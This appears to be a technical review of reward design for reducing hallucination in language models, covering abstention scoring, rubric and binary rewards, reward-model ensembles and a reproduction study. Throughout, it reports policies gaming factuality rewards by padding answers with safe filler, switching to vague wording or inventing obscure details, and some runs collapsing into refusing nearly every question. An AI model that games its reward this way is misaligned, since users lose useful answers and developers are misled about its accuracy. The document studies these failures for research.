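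Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They argue that hallucinations persist partly because developers choose and tune models to do well on such tests. Guessing does raise a model's expected score when "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. But they didn't train models under different scoring rules, so it is still unclear how much of today's hallucination comes from this cause.

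Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

| Right, abstain, wrong | Answering pays above | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0% | Most benchmarks |
| 1, 0.1, 0 | 10% | Wang and colleagues |
| 1, 0, −1 | 50% | Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.5 |
| 2, 1, −1 | 67% | Ren and colleagues |
| 1, 0, −3 | 75% | Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.75 |
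| 1, 0, −9 | 90% | Kalai and colleagues, t = 0.9 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

Rewarding abstention is equivalent to penalising errors. Rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error are a shifted and rescaled version of 1, 0 and −3. GRPO standardises the scores within each group, so both versions produce identical advantages if the reward has no other terms.

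Standardising also gives a small abstention reward a large effect. Suppose the policy responds to a question four times under the 1, 0.1, 0 rule, giving three wrong answers and one "I don't know". The abstention's advantage is +1.7 and each wrong answer's is −0.6, the same as if abstaining had earned a full point. If one of the three answers had been right, the abstention's reward would have been below the group's average, and its advantage would have been −0.4. Training therefore encourages abstention mainly on questions that the policy keeps getting wrong, which is what a developer would want.

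This may help explain why models learn to abstain so quickly. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, MiMo's hallucination rate on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy rose mostly afterwards. Accuracy rose substantially overall, from 36.5% to 45.9%, although the training questions also came from TriviaQA.

On harder questions, the whole improvement can come from the model abstaining more often. Ren and colleagues report that their method cut wrong answers on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, by 20.3 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Converting their percentages to counts for the 300 test questions gives the following.

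| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| After training | 5 | 173 | 122 |

The model answered the same number of questions correctly as before and gave 61 fewer false answers, so users are better off. But a developer who looked only at the drop in wrong answers might think the model had become more knowledgeable.

The trained model was right on fewer than 3% of the questions it chose to answer, far below the 67% accuracy above which answering scores better than declining. It would have scored higher by declining almost everything, so it was far from fully exploiting its reward. Amatya and colleagues found that some of their attempts to reproduce the method did exploit it fully, collapsing into refusals.

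Other terms in a reward can also move the threshold. The *KnowRL* reward adds up to 1 point for the share of supported facts in the policy's reasoning. If the reasoning behind a refusal scores 0.5 higher on this term than the reasoning behind a guess, the threshold rises from 67% to 83%. A policy could easily gain that 0.5 by restating a few well-known facts before declining to answer.

A policy may also learn to abstain only when the prompt suggests it. Wang and colleagues trained one model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested it without that instruction, it recognised none of the unanswerable questions. A test that includes the instruction would therefore be a poor guide to how the model behaves when users leave it out. The researchers recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions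 that a developer gives a model.

### How the error penalty changes the verdict on a remedy

The later paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tests how much the scoring rule matters on four models that were among the strongest in late 2025. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The table covers 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they are approximate.

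| Model | Right | Wrong | Score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The consistency check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when the scoring subtracted one point per error. GPT-5's right answers fell by 7 points and its wrong answers fell by 30, a tradeoff most people asking a factual question would probably accept.

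When the researchers stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points in the question, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better to decline every question. If a policy starts training overconfident and the penalty is severe, refusing every question would immediately improve its score. Answering would still score higher on questions that the policy usually gets right, but an update that makes refusal more likely on hard questions may also make it more likely on easy ones. Starting with a mild penalty and raising it later might reduce that risk.

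A developer should therefore report right, wrong and declined answers separately. Tracking the questions that the original model answered correctly also helps. If the trained model now declines many of them, it is not answering questions it can answer.

### Adding claims that don't help

Leaving one claim out of a biography is a small abstention, and the scoring formula sets a threshold for that too. Take an answer with F supported claims out of T, and consider adding one more claim that has a probability q of finding support:

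- Precision, F ÷ T, rises on average if q is greater than F ÷ T.
- Smoothed precision, F ÷ (T + 1), rises on average if q is greater than F ÷ (T + 1), which is the answer's current score.
- An all-or-nothing score never rises, because the extra claim multiplies the chance of full marks by q, and q can't exceed 1.

Among the three biographies of the little-known scientist, answer A has 15 supported claims out of 20. Its smoothed precision is 0.71, so adding any claim with a better than 71% chance of support raises its expected score. For answer B, which has two safe claims, the threshold is 67%. "She worked with other researchers" would clear both thresholds for almost any scientist. Under the all-or-nothing rule, adding that sentence can only hurt, and deleting a doubtful claim always helps. An all-or-nothing reward therefore tends to shorten answers, as it did for MiMo and Qwen3, while smoothed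 precision can lengthen them with safe statements.

Chen and colleagues saw the second effect when they trained Llama 3.1 8B. In their comparison of rewards, rewarding precision alone made answers longer, and supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. This contradicts their warning that such a reward leads to short answers. The answer about Leon Wildes that turned into a lesson on immigration law is an extreme case of the same effect.

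Their full reward combines smoothed precision with the detail term and the bonus for beating the original model's answer:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × relevance.

Relevance is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and λ and μ are weights. An answer in the wrong format gets a total reward of −1. The judge is the original Llama, which first writes its own answer to the question and then compares the two answers. Its instructions cover general quality as well as relevance, so the relevance term also protects against other declines in quality.

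The researchers trained a separate model with each combination below. The results are averages over six question sets, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
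| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rows show excellent results in every column but the last. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated the answers much lower. Chen and colleagues found that the policy had added correct but general statements with little bearing on the question.

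The counts also suggest this. The detail term added 8.3 supported claims per answer and only 0.4 unsupported ones, so about 95% of the extra claims were supported, compared with about 75% of claims without the term. A policy that fails to support a quarter of its claims is unlikely to have added eight more relevant facts with so few errors. When extra claims are much more accurate than the rest, a developer should read them.

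Replacing the detail term with the relevance term fixed most of this. Precision was 1.6 points lower than when rewarding precision alone, and the win rate rose by 11 points. With a detail weight of 0.1, supported claims jumped to 44.2 and the win rate fell below 50%, so filler seems to have returned despite the relevance term.

### Results on the six sets of questions

Chen and colleagues chose as their main model the policy whose reward has terms for precision and relevance but not detail. Its results vary across the six sets. AlpacaFact contains factual requests from a collection of real-world instructions, FAVA contains questions that require several sources, and the last two sets are deliberately difficult.

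| Questions | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% → 79.4% | 36.8 → 37.2 | 65.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% → 70.3% | 30.7 → 30.8 | 51.3% |
| AlpacaFact | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 | 50.4% |
| Biography | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 | 59.8% |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% → 77.1% | 28.3 → 34.3 | 52.8% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% → 54.8% | 7.8 → 20.2 | 47.1% |

The results on LongFact are the clearest sign of a real improvement. The trained model made about as many supported claims as before and far fewer unsupported ones, and GPT-4o usually picked its answers as better.

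The Factory-Hard results are harder to interpret. The dataset consists of questions on which even leading models get most claims wrong. After training, supported claims more than doubled, but GPT-4o slightly preferred the original answers. Training may have drawn out knowledge that the model had not been using. It may also have led the model to replace wrong specifics with safe general statements, which would explain why the answers were no more useful.

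Filtering the training data by length doesn't prevent filler. The DPO model that Chen and colleagues trained on pairs of similar length reached 67.8% precision, almost as high as the main model's, but its win rate was only 37.8%.

All of these figures come from automatic scorers. VeriScore supplied the training reward and, in its original form, the test results, so any type of claim that it overrates would raise both. GPT-4o's judgments are partly independent because it is a stronger judge than the one used in training, but nobody checked the answers by hand. Amatya and colleagues didn't reproduce the gains in a much shorter training run. They found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies, even with the relevance term switched on.

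### The three-part reward applied to A, B and C

Applying the reward to the three biographies shows what the relevance term can and cannot prevent. The scores below assume that μ is 0.1 and that only A, which stays on the subject and covers it properly, beats the original model's answer.

| Detail weight (λ) | A | B | C | μ needed for A to beat C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
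| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 0.30 |

Answer C, which is mostly off-topic, scores highest in every setting. In the main model's setting (first row), A scores 15 ÷ 21 + 0.1 = 0.81 and C scores 38 ÷ 41 = 0.93. A would score highest only if the relevance weight exceeded about 0.21.

The same weight worked reasonably well in the experiment, probably because most filler is less extreme than C. Suppose the policy pads A with ten true but useless claims. Smoothed precision rises from 0.71 to 25 ÷ 31, or 0.81, a gain of 0.09. If the padding makes A lose the comparison, A also loses 0.1, so its total reward falls. With twelve such claims, the gain is just over 0.10, and padding raises the total reward again. So a weight of 0.1 discourages moderate digressions but not a complete change of subject.

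The comparison also has only two outcomes, so an answer that wins narrowly gets the same bonus as one that wins easily. A policy whose answers win easily can therefore add some filler and still get the bonus. If all four answers in a GRPO group lose, the relevance term is zero for each of them, and the least relevant may still get the highest reward.

A larger weight can instead give a higher score to an answer with fewer supported claims. With μ at 0.3, an answer with 9 supported claims out of 20 that wins the comparison scores 9 ÷ 21 + 0.3 = 0.73, while an answer with 15 out of 20 that loses scores 15 ÷ 21 = 0.71. Training would then favour whichever answers the judge picks, and this judge is an 8-billion-parameter model with no sources to consult. Rubric rewards, which score an answer against written criteria, are another way to require relevant content.

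### Vaguer wording

A policy can also raise its score by replacing a precise claim with a sentence that the verifier will not check. VeriScore's extractor skips statements it classifies as unverifiable, and the judge in Wang and colleagues' experiment passed sentences that needed no support. If sentences such as "her work reflected the spirit of the time" replaced A's five unsupported claims, and the extractor skipped them all, A's smoothed precision would rise from 0.71 to 15 ÷ 16, or 0.94, which is slightly higher than C's.

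Deleting the five claims would have the same effect on the score. But the vague version still looks like a full biography, so a length check or a hurried judge would probably miss the lost information.

Little evidence shows that training produces such wording. Chen and colleagues print two answers to a question about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original Llama's answer includes a founder, an exact founding date, and a figure for annual emergency visits, and it lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a staff psychiatrist. The trained model's answer omits all of this, describes the emergency department only as one of the busiest in the city, and adds the hospital's street address.

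Most of those changes are improvements. But the trained answer also includes vague claims that the hospital adapted "to the needs of the city" and that its location makes it easily accessible. This is one example chosen by the researchers, so it can't show how common such claims are. Some of the corrections made by Prasad and colleagues' policy were similarly vague.

Vague wording is sometimes the right choice. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the model has learned only the season, the second answer is the honest one, although a test that accepts only the exact date would give it no credit. Vague wording is a fault when the model could have reliably stated the precise fact.

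A developer can check whether training is making a model leave out details by counting names, dates and figures per hundred words as training proceeds. If they become rarer, the developer can ask the trained model for each missing detail directly, several times. Consistently correct answers would mean that training had taught the model to leave out things it knew.

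## Combining rewards and limiting the damage from scorer errors

Developers who want accurate answers with enough detail have to reward both accuracy and detail. They can add the two scores or multiply them, and grade accuracy by degrees or as pass or fail. They can reward detail in general or the specific information each question calls for. To reduce the harm from a mistaken score, they can make the scorer more cautious or use several scorers.

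### A checklist for each question

The three-part reward from Chen and colleagues at Meta can count any supported claim as detail, so a model can earn reward by adding filler. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead gave each question a rubric, a checklist of up to 25 points that a good answer should cover. In 2025, the same team had trained MiMo and Qwen3 with an all-or-nothing reward, and the answers lost detail.

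GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each drafted a checklist from the question and any reference text. GPT-OSS-120B then merged the drafts, removed duplicates and marked a point as required if either draft did. The score is

coverage = 0.8 × share of required points covered + 0.2 × share of optional points covered,

where the second part counts only once the answer covers every required point. An answer with eight of ten required points scores 0.64, however many optional points it adds.

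Filler gets no reward unless it is on the checklist, but the checklist itself can be wrong. Half of the training prompts came without a document, so for those the drafting models had to rely on their own knowledge. If a drafting model invented a point, the merged checklist would probably keep it, and training would reward the policy for repeating it.

### Adding the scores or multiplying them

Wang and colleagues score accuracy as 1 if a judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence, and 0 otherwise. A developer could use this score as a gate by multiplying it by coverage. A complete answer, with coverage of 1, would then earn 0 × 1 = 0 if it had one unsupported sentence. An equally weighted sum would instead give that answer 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

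The three biographies show how much this choice matters. Suppose the rubric for the little-known scientist has ten required points. Answer A covers eight, B covers one, and C, which is mostly off topic, covers two. The first column gives the scores for a complete answer with 19 of its 20 claims supported.

| Reward | Complete, one error | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail × coverage | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
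| ½ pass or fail + ½ coverage | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| ½ precision + ½ coverage | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

B's two safe sentences score highest under the gate and, narrowly, under the half-and-half sum, so adding the scores doesn't remove the incentive to give safe answers. The sum helps most on hard questions, where every answer in a GRPO group may contain an error. In that case the gate gives them all zero and the policy learns nothing from them, while the sum still favours the more complete ones.

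The sum also gives a complete answer 0.5 whether it has one unsupported sentence or ten, because its accuracy score is still pass or fail. Replacing that score with precision, as in the last row, fixes this and puts A ahead of B and C. Wang and colleagues don't report testing that version.

### Five rewards on two models

Wang and colleagues compared five rewards. In the formulas below, G is the pass-or-fail accuracy score, C is coverage and F is the number of supported sentences. R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise.

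| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Support only | G |
| Support and general detail | G + 0.1 × log(1 + F) + 0.1 × R |
| Support and rubric | 0.5G + 0.5C |
| Rubric only | C |
| Soft mix | 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1R |

They trained Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half with documents and half open requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In early runs with the support-only reward, the DeepSeek model's answers became much shorter within a few steps, so they added a penalty for very short answers.

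The first three columns of results are averages over four tests: questions about supplied documents, LongFact, and biographies with and without reference text. The last two columns cover tasks unlike those tests. They are CL-bench, which scores answers against checklists, and creative writing, measured by how often a judge preferred the model's text to a fixed competitor's.

| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
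|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Support and general detail | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| Support and rubric | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| Rubric only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |
| Soft mix | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek, original | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
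| Support only | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| Support and general detail | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| Support and rubric | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| Rubric only | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| Soft mix | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled Qwen's share of fully supported answers but cut its coverage by about a quarter. Rewarding the rubric alone produced the most complete answers, but fewer than one in ten had no unsupported sentences. Only the soft mix improved on the original model in support, coverage and both unfamiliar tasks for both model families, though some gains were tiny. For example, DeepSeek's creative-writing score rose only from 0.046 to 0.058.

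Support-only training did badly on the unfamiliar tasks, and rubric-only training did well. This is not very surprising, because making things up is not a fault in fiction, and CL-bench uses checklists much like those in the rubric reward. The harm from support-only training still matters, because a developer who tested only for hallucination would miss it.

The preference bonus has a weight of only 0.1, but it seems to matter. On Qwen, the mix with the bonus scored 0.292 for creative writing, compared with 0.180 for support and rubric without it. On DeepSeek, the version with the bonus had far fewer fully supported answers.

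The paper's separate results for each test change the picture somewhat. On biographies without reference text, the original Qwen had a coverage of 0.39, and every trained version had 0.05 or less, including the one trained only for coverage. A collapse under all five rewards suggests a difference in how the original was tested, or some side effect of training that has nothing to do with the choice of reward. Without that test, the averages are:

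| Qwen3-4B, three tests | Fully supported answers | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Support only | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Rubric only | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Soft mix | 0.36 | 0.65 |

Support-only training now reduces coverage much less, and the soft mix looks better than in the main results. For DeepSeek, three rows of the main table don match the averages of the separate results. The main table appears to swap the support-only and general-detail rows, and the soft mix averages 0.45 for support and 0.44 for coverage. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern.

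The judge used the same instructions in training and in the main tests, so a policy that had learned to satisfy the judge would also score well in those tests. Wang and colleagues write that gated rewards do poorly on unfamiliar tasks but publish no results for a gate, so the case against multiplying rewards rests mostly on the arithmetic.

### A binary reward that penalises only contradictions

An all-or-nothing reward worked much better in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025). The paper's binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. Claims that the documents don't mention don't lower the reward.

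They took prompts from WildChat whose answers contained checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google with an existing answer to each prompt, saved up to ten web pages, and dropped prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picked the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B compared them with the whole answer in one pass. Skipping claim extraction made this two to four times faster than scoring with VeriScore.

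The table compares the result with a VeriScore reward on Qwen3-8B. WildHallucinations has questions about a wide range of people and things, many of them obscure. PopQA and GPQA have short answers, and the model could reply "I don't know".

| Measure | Original | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Incorrect claims, WildHallucinations | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
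| Wrong answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval, a test of general chat | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The binary and VeriScore rewards reduced errors on long answers by similar amounts, but the VeriScore reward did much more damage to general chat. In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in wrong claims.

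The comparison is a little unfair to VeriScore, because the VeriScore reward here apparently lacked the relevance term that Chen and colleagues at Meta had added to prevent this kind of decline. The researchers also ended a run once any score on the general tests fell by more than 10%, so the models kept their skills partly because training stopped in time.

Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried three rewards between the two. One turned VeriScore into pass or fail at a 50% threshold, one used the share of claims that nothing contradicted, and one had the verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. All three did worse on the balance of accuracy and usefulness. The second led the policy to add correct but less relevant statements, and the third let the policy exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The reward that worked needed both a binary score and a rule against contradictions,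 applied to the answer as a whole.

### Why detail survived in one study and not the other

A refusal contains nothing to contradict, so the binary reward gives "I don't know" the same 1 as a correct answer. The threshold formula for abstention implies that answering never has a higher expected reward than declining, even for a policy that is 99% sure, so a policy that followed this reward alone could refuse everything.

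That didn't happen. The trained 8-billion-parameter model declined 55% of PopQA questions and 28% of GPQA questions. Based on the published percentages, the share of questions it answered correctly fell only from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from 49% to 44% on GPQA. When it had to answer every question, it was as accurate as before training.

The KL penalty probably explains much of this. With a KL penalty of weight β, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward ÷ β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Under a binary reward, all passing answers get the same multiplier, so they keep their original proportions. Suppose the original model writes 20-claim answers 90% of the time and 5-claim answers 10% of the time, and each claim has a 95% chance of passing. After ideal training, long answers would still make up about 81% of the total. Without the penalty,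 always writing short answers would give the highest average reward.

A graded score doesn't have this protection. With β at 0.001, a difference of 0.01 in score would multiply the odds of one answer relative to another by about 22,000. Small biases in the scorer, such as one towards a certain style, could then outweigh what the model had learned about good answers.

Real training only approximates the ideal, and the results depend on β, the weight of the KL penalty. In one comparison by Chen, Asai and colleagues, a β of 0.001 led to very short, uninformative answers, and a β of 0.003 prevented this. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty did not measurably improve the true reward, but their reward model did not give pass-or-fail scores. The rubric study's published settings list no KL penalty.

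The standard of evidence differs too. The judge in the rubric study marks a factual sentence in a document-based answer as unsupported if no clear excerpt backs it. Among the claims that Song and colleagues had people check, 55% had support and only 3% were contradicted. If those rates applied independently to each claim, an answer would pass as follows:

| Claims in the answer | No claim contradicted | Every claim supported |
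|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 5% |
| 20 | 54% | Less than 0.001% |

Both rules favour the shorter answer, but the rule that requires support does so overwhelmingly. The gentler rule lets through invented claims that no document mentions. An account of Storyhouse, the Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist, would probably pass. Chen, Asai and colleagues limited this risk by keeping only prompts with several relevant pages. Their tests of long answers required support, and scores on those tests also improved.

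The prompts may also have contributed. Half of the prompts in the rubric study came with a document, and a policy can answer those safely by copying a sentence or two from it. The prompts for the binary reward were all ordinary requests without a document.

The two results may also differ less than they appear to. On biographies with reference text, the rubric study's support-only reward left Qwen's coverage almost unchanged (0.59 before training, 0.61 after). Qwen's large losses in coverage came from questions about supplied documents and from the odd results on biographies without reference text. DeepSeek's coverage, however, fell steeply on biographies as well. No experiment has yet varied the KL penalty, the prompts and the standard of evidence separately, so a developer who wants to use a binary reward should probably copy the whole recipe.

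### Reward models that give unfamiliar claims low scores

Verifiers can look things up, but a reward model must judge claims from what it learned in training. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the model has learned nothing relevant, by training reward models to label answers to trivia and exam questions as true or false. The model tended to call unfamiliar answers true at test time if the unfamiliar training examples were all true, and false if they were all false.

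This matters because training examples often come from a much stronger model than the reward model. For example, if a small reward model is trained on a stronger model's biographies, many of the obscure details in them are correct. The small model can't verify them, so it learns to usually give obscure details a high score. The policy can then raise its reward by inventing obscure details.

To fix this, Kang and colleagues take the training examples from the same base model that the reward model is built on. When that model writes about an unfamiliar person, it mostly gets the details wrong, so these examples mostly have low scores. The researchers had Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, then used FActScore to give each answer 2 points per true fact and −3 per false one, so stating a fact raises the expected score only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. They trained a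 conservative reward model on these answers and a standard one on answers from GPT-3.5, and used each for PPO.

| Share of facts that were true | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47% | 45% |
| Standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The two trained policies generated about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the conservative reward model generated far fewer false ones. Its answers could become less specific. For the film *The Whales of August*, the original model named the characters, the actors and a fictional town. The trained model wrote only that the story was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

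Caution may not be the whole explanation, because the conservative model's training examples also resembled the answers it later scored. The examples came from the same base model as the policy, and Malik and colleagues found that reward models related to the policy generally work better. FActScore also supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so its mistakes would not show up in the results.

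### Taking the lowest of several scores

Another form of caution is to train several reward models and distrust an answer when they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways:

mean = the average of the five scores

worst case = the lowest of the five scores

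variance-penalised = the mean − λ × the variance of the five scores.

Suppose four models score an answer at 0.5 and the fifth, which has a flaw, scores it at 3. The mean is 1.0, so averaging ranks this answer above one that all five models score at 0.9. The worst-case score is 0.5, and so is the variance-penalised score with λ at 0.5, because the variance is 1. Both cautious methods therefore rank the other answer higher.

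Coste and colleagues used the same kind of set-up as Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement and much smaller proxies. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between raters. In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers, neither cautious method led to over-optimisation. With noisy labels, the ensembles' final quality was up to about 75% higher than the average for a single reward model, but using the plain mean of the ensemble's scores led to over-optimisation.

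For PPO, the cautious ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with almost no loss of quality. With a single reward model, stopping it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality. An ensemble of four or five models seemed to be enough.

Five reward models also require more computation than one. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that require less, such as giving one network several scoring layers or averaging the parameters of separately trained reward models into a single model.

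### Errors that every scorer shares

An ensemble can detect a mistake only if its members disagree about it. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how often members share the same mistakes. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. They disagreed much more about answers from a policy trained to score highly on one of them, especially if the models had been pretrained with different seeds.

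Ensembles whose members came from different initial runs therefore worked better. In best-of-n on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than the original policy's 90% of the time with these ensembles, 87.3% when the members shared an initial run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. Unlike Coste and colleagues, the researchers found that using the ensemble's lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives, although cautious methods did slightly better with small reward models.

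Taking the lowest score also requires the models' scores to be on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes only the gaps between a model's scores, so one model's scores for a prompt may all be 10 points higher than another's. The lowest score would then always come from the second model. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a training term that pulls each pair's scores towards zero.

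No ensemble in the study removed the faults that all its members rewarded. Policies trained for helpfulness put about half of their answers in list form, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Reddit summaries doubled in length. When the reward was an entailment classifier like Roit and colleagues', news summaries quickly became shorter and began to omit numbers under every member of the ensemble. Ensembles helped only slightly on that task. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every model rewards short answers because they are such an easy way to score well on factuality.

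Adding more factuality scorers won't penalize missing information, even if they use different evidence. A web search, a probe and an entailment classifier could all correctly give a high score to a two-sentence biography that contains nothing false. Some other part of the reward, such as coverage of a rubric, has to fall when information is missing.

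## Judging whether the trained model hallucinates less

Most of the gains in earlier sections come from developers testing their own methods, often with the same kind of verifier that supplied the reward. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published what they describe as the first independent reproduction of five of these methods. They rebuilt each one in its original set-up, then trained all five on a single model and compared them on the same tests. No method reproduced in full, and none clearly beat the model they started from overall. However, much of the training was on a far smaller scale than in the original papers, so the failures are limited evidence against the methods.

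### The five methods

| Method | What the model learns from | Update rule |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Pairs of its own answers, ranked by factual precision | DPO |
| FactAlign | Single answers and single sentences, each labelled good or bad | KTO, a relative of DPO that needs no pairs |
| KnowRL | +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining, −1 for a wrong answer, plus terms for format and supported reasoning | GRPO |
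| FactGRPO | The three-part reward from Chen and colleagues at Meta | A variant of GRPO |
| FAITH | A reward from −2 to +2 that depends on what the model seems to have learned | PPO |

FLAME, FactGRPO, KnowRL and FAITH also begin by training the model to imitate example answers. For factual questions, FLAME uses the model's own answers as examples, because imitating facts it never learned could teach the model to make up facts. FAITH samples several answers to each question and uses how well they agree to estimate whether the model has the relevant knowledge. It adds that estimate to the prompt and, in a final stage, corrects answers using retrieved text.

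### Results in the original set-ups

| Method and measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, gain in biography FActScore over standard DPO | +5.6 points | +2.6 points |
| FLAME, general win rate against standard DPO | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 points | −2.6 points |
| KnowRL, SimpleQA accuracy when attempting | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
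| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH, gain in precision from PPO | +1.2 points | +0.3 points |

FLAME still improved factuality, but the results did not support its developers' claim that it does so without reducing helpfulness. The researchers had to replace FLAME's unreleased reward models and use a newer judge, which may explain some of the discrepancy with the original findings.

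The released FactAlign model made 19% fewer unsupported claims and 6% more supported ones than its starting model, but retraining a small Gemma model with FactAlign made it worse. The retraining left out a collection of general preference data. The original paper had also found no gain without it, so this data may matter as much as the factuality labels.

FactGRPO ran for 400 training steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original work. The average reward rose only slightly, from 0.70 in the first 80 steps to 0.72 in the last 80. The policy had barely begun to learn what earns a high reward, so this run gives little evidence about what happens once it has.

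The FAITH reproduction left out the final retrieval stage and trained for about a fifth of one pass through the data. FAITH's estimator classified 17% to 56% of the test questions as unknown to the model, depending on the dataset, but the trained model almost never declined to answer one.

### How KnowRL collapsed into refusals

Under KnowRL's rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the policy is more than 67% likely to be right. Amatya and colleagues ran the training five times, with and without the initial imitation stage and at two learning rates. The released code sets a learning rate ten times higher than the one in the paper. The table gives the refusal rate at three stages of training.

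| Run | First fifth | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation stage, paper's learning rate | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No imitation stage, paper's rate | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| The same, with a coding error repaired | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| No imitation stage, released rate | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Imitation stage, released rate | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

The coding error removed the tag that opens the model's reasoning, which cut the facts available to the reward from 11.8 to 5.3 per answer. Fixing the error did not prevent the collapse.

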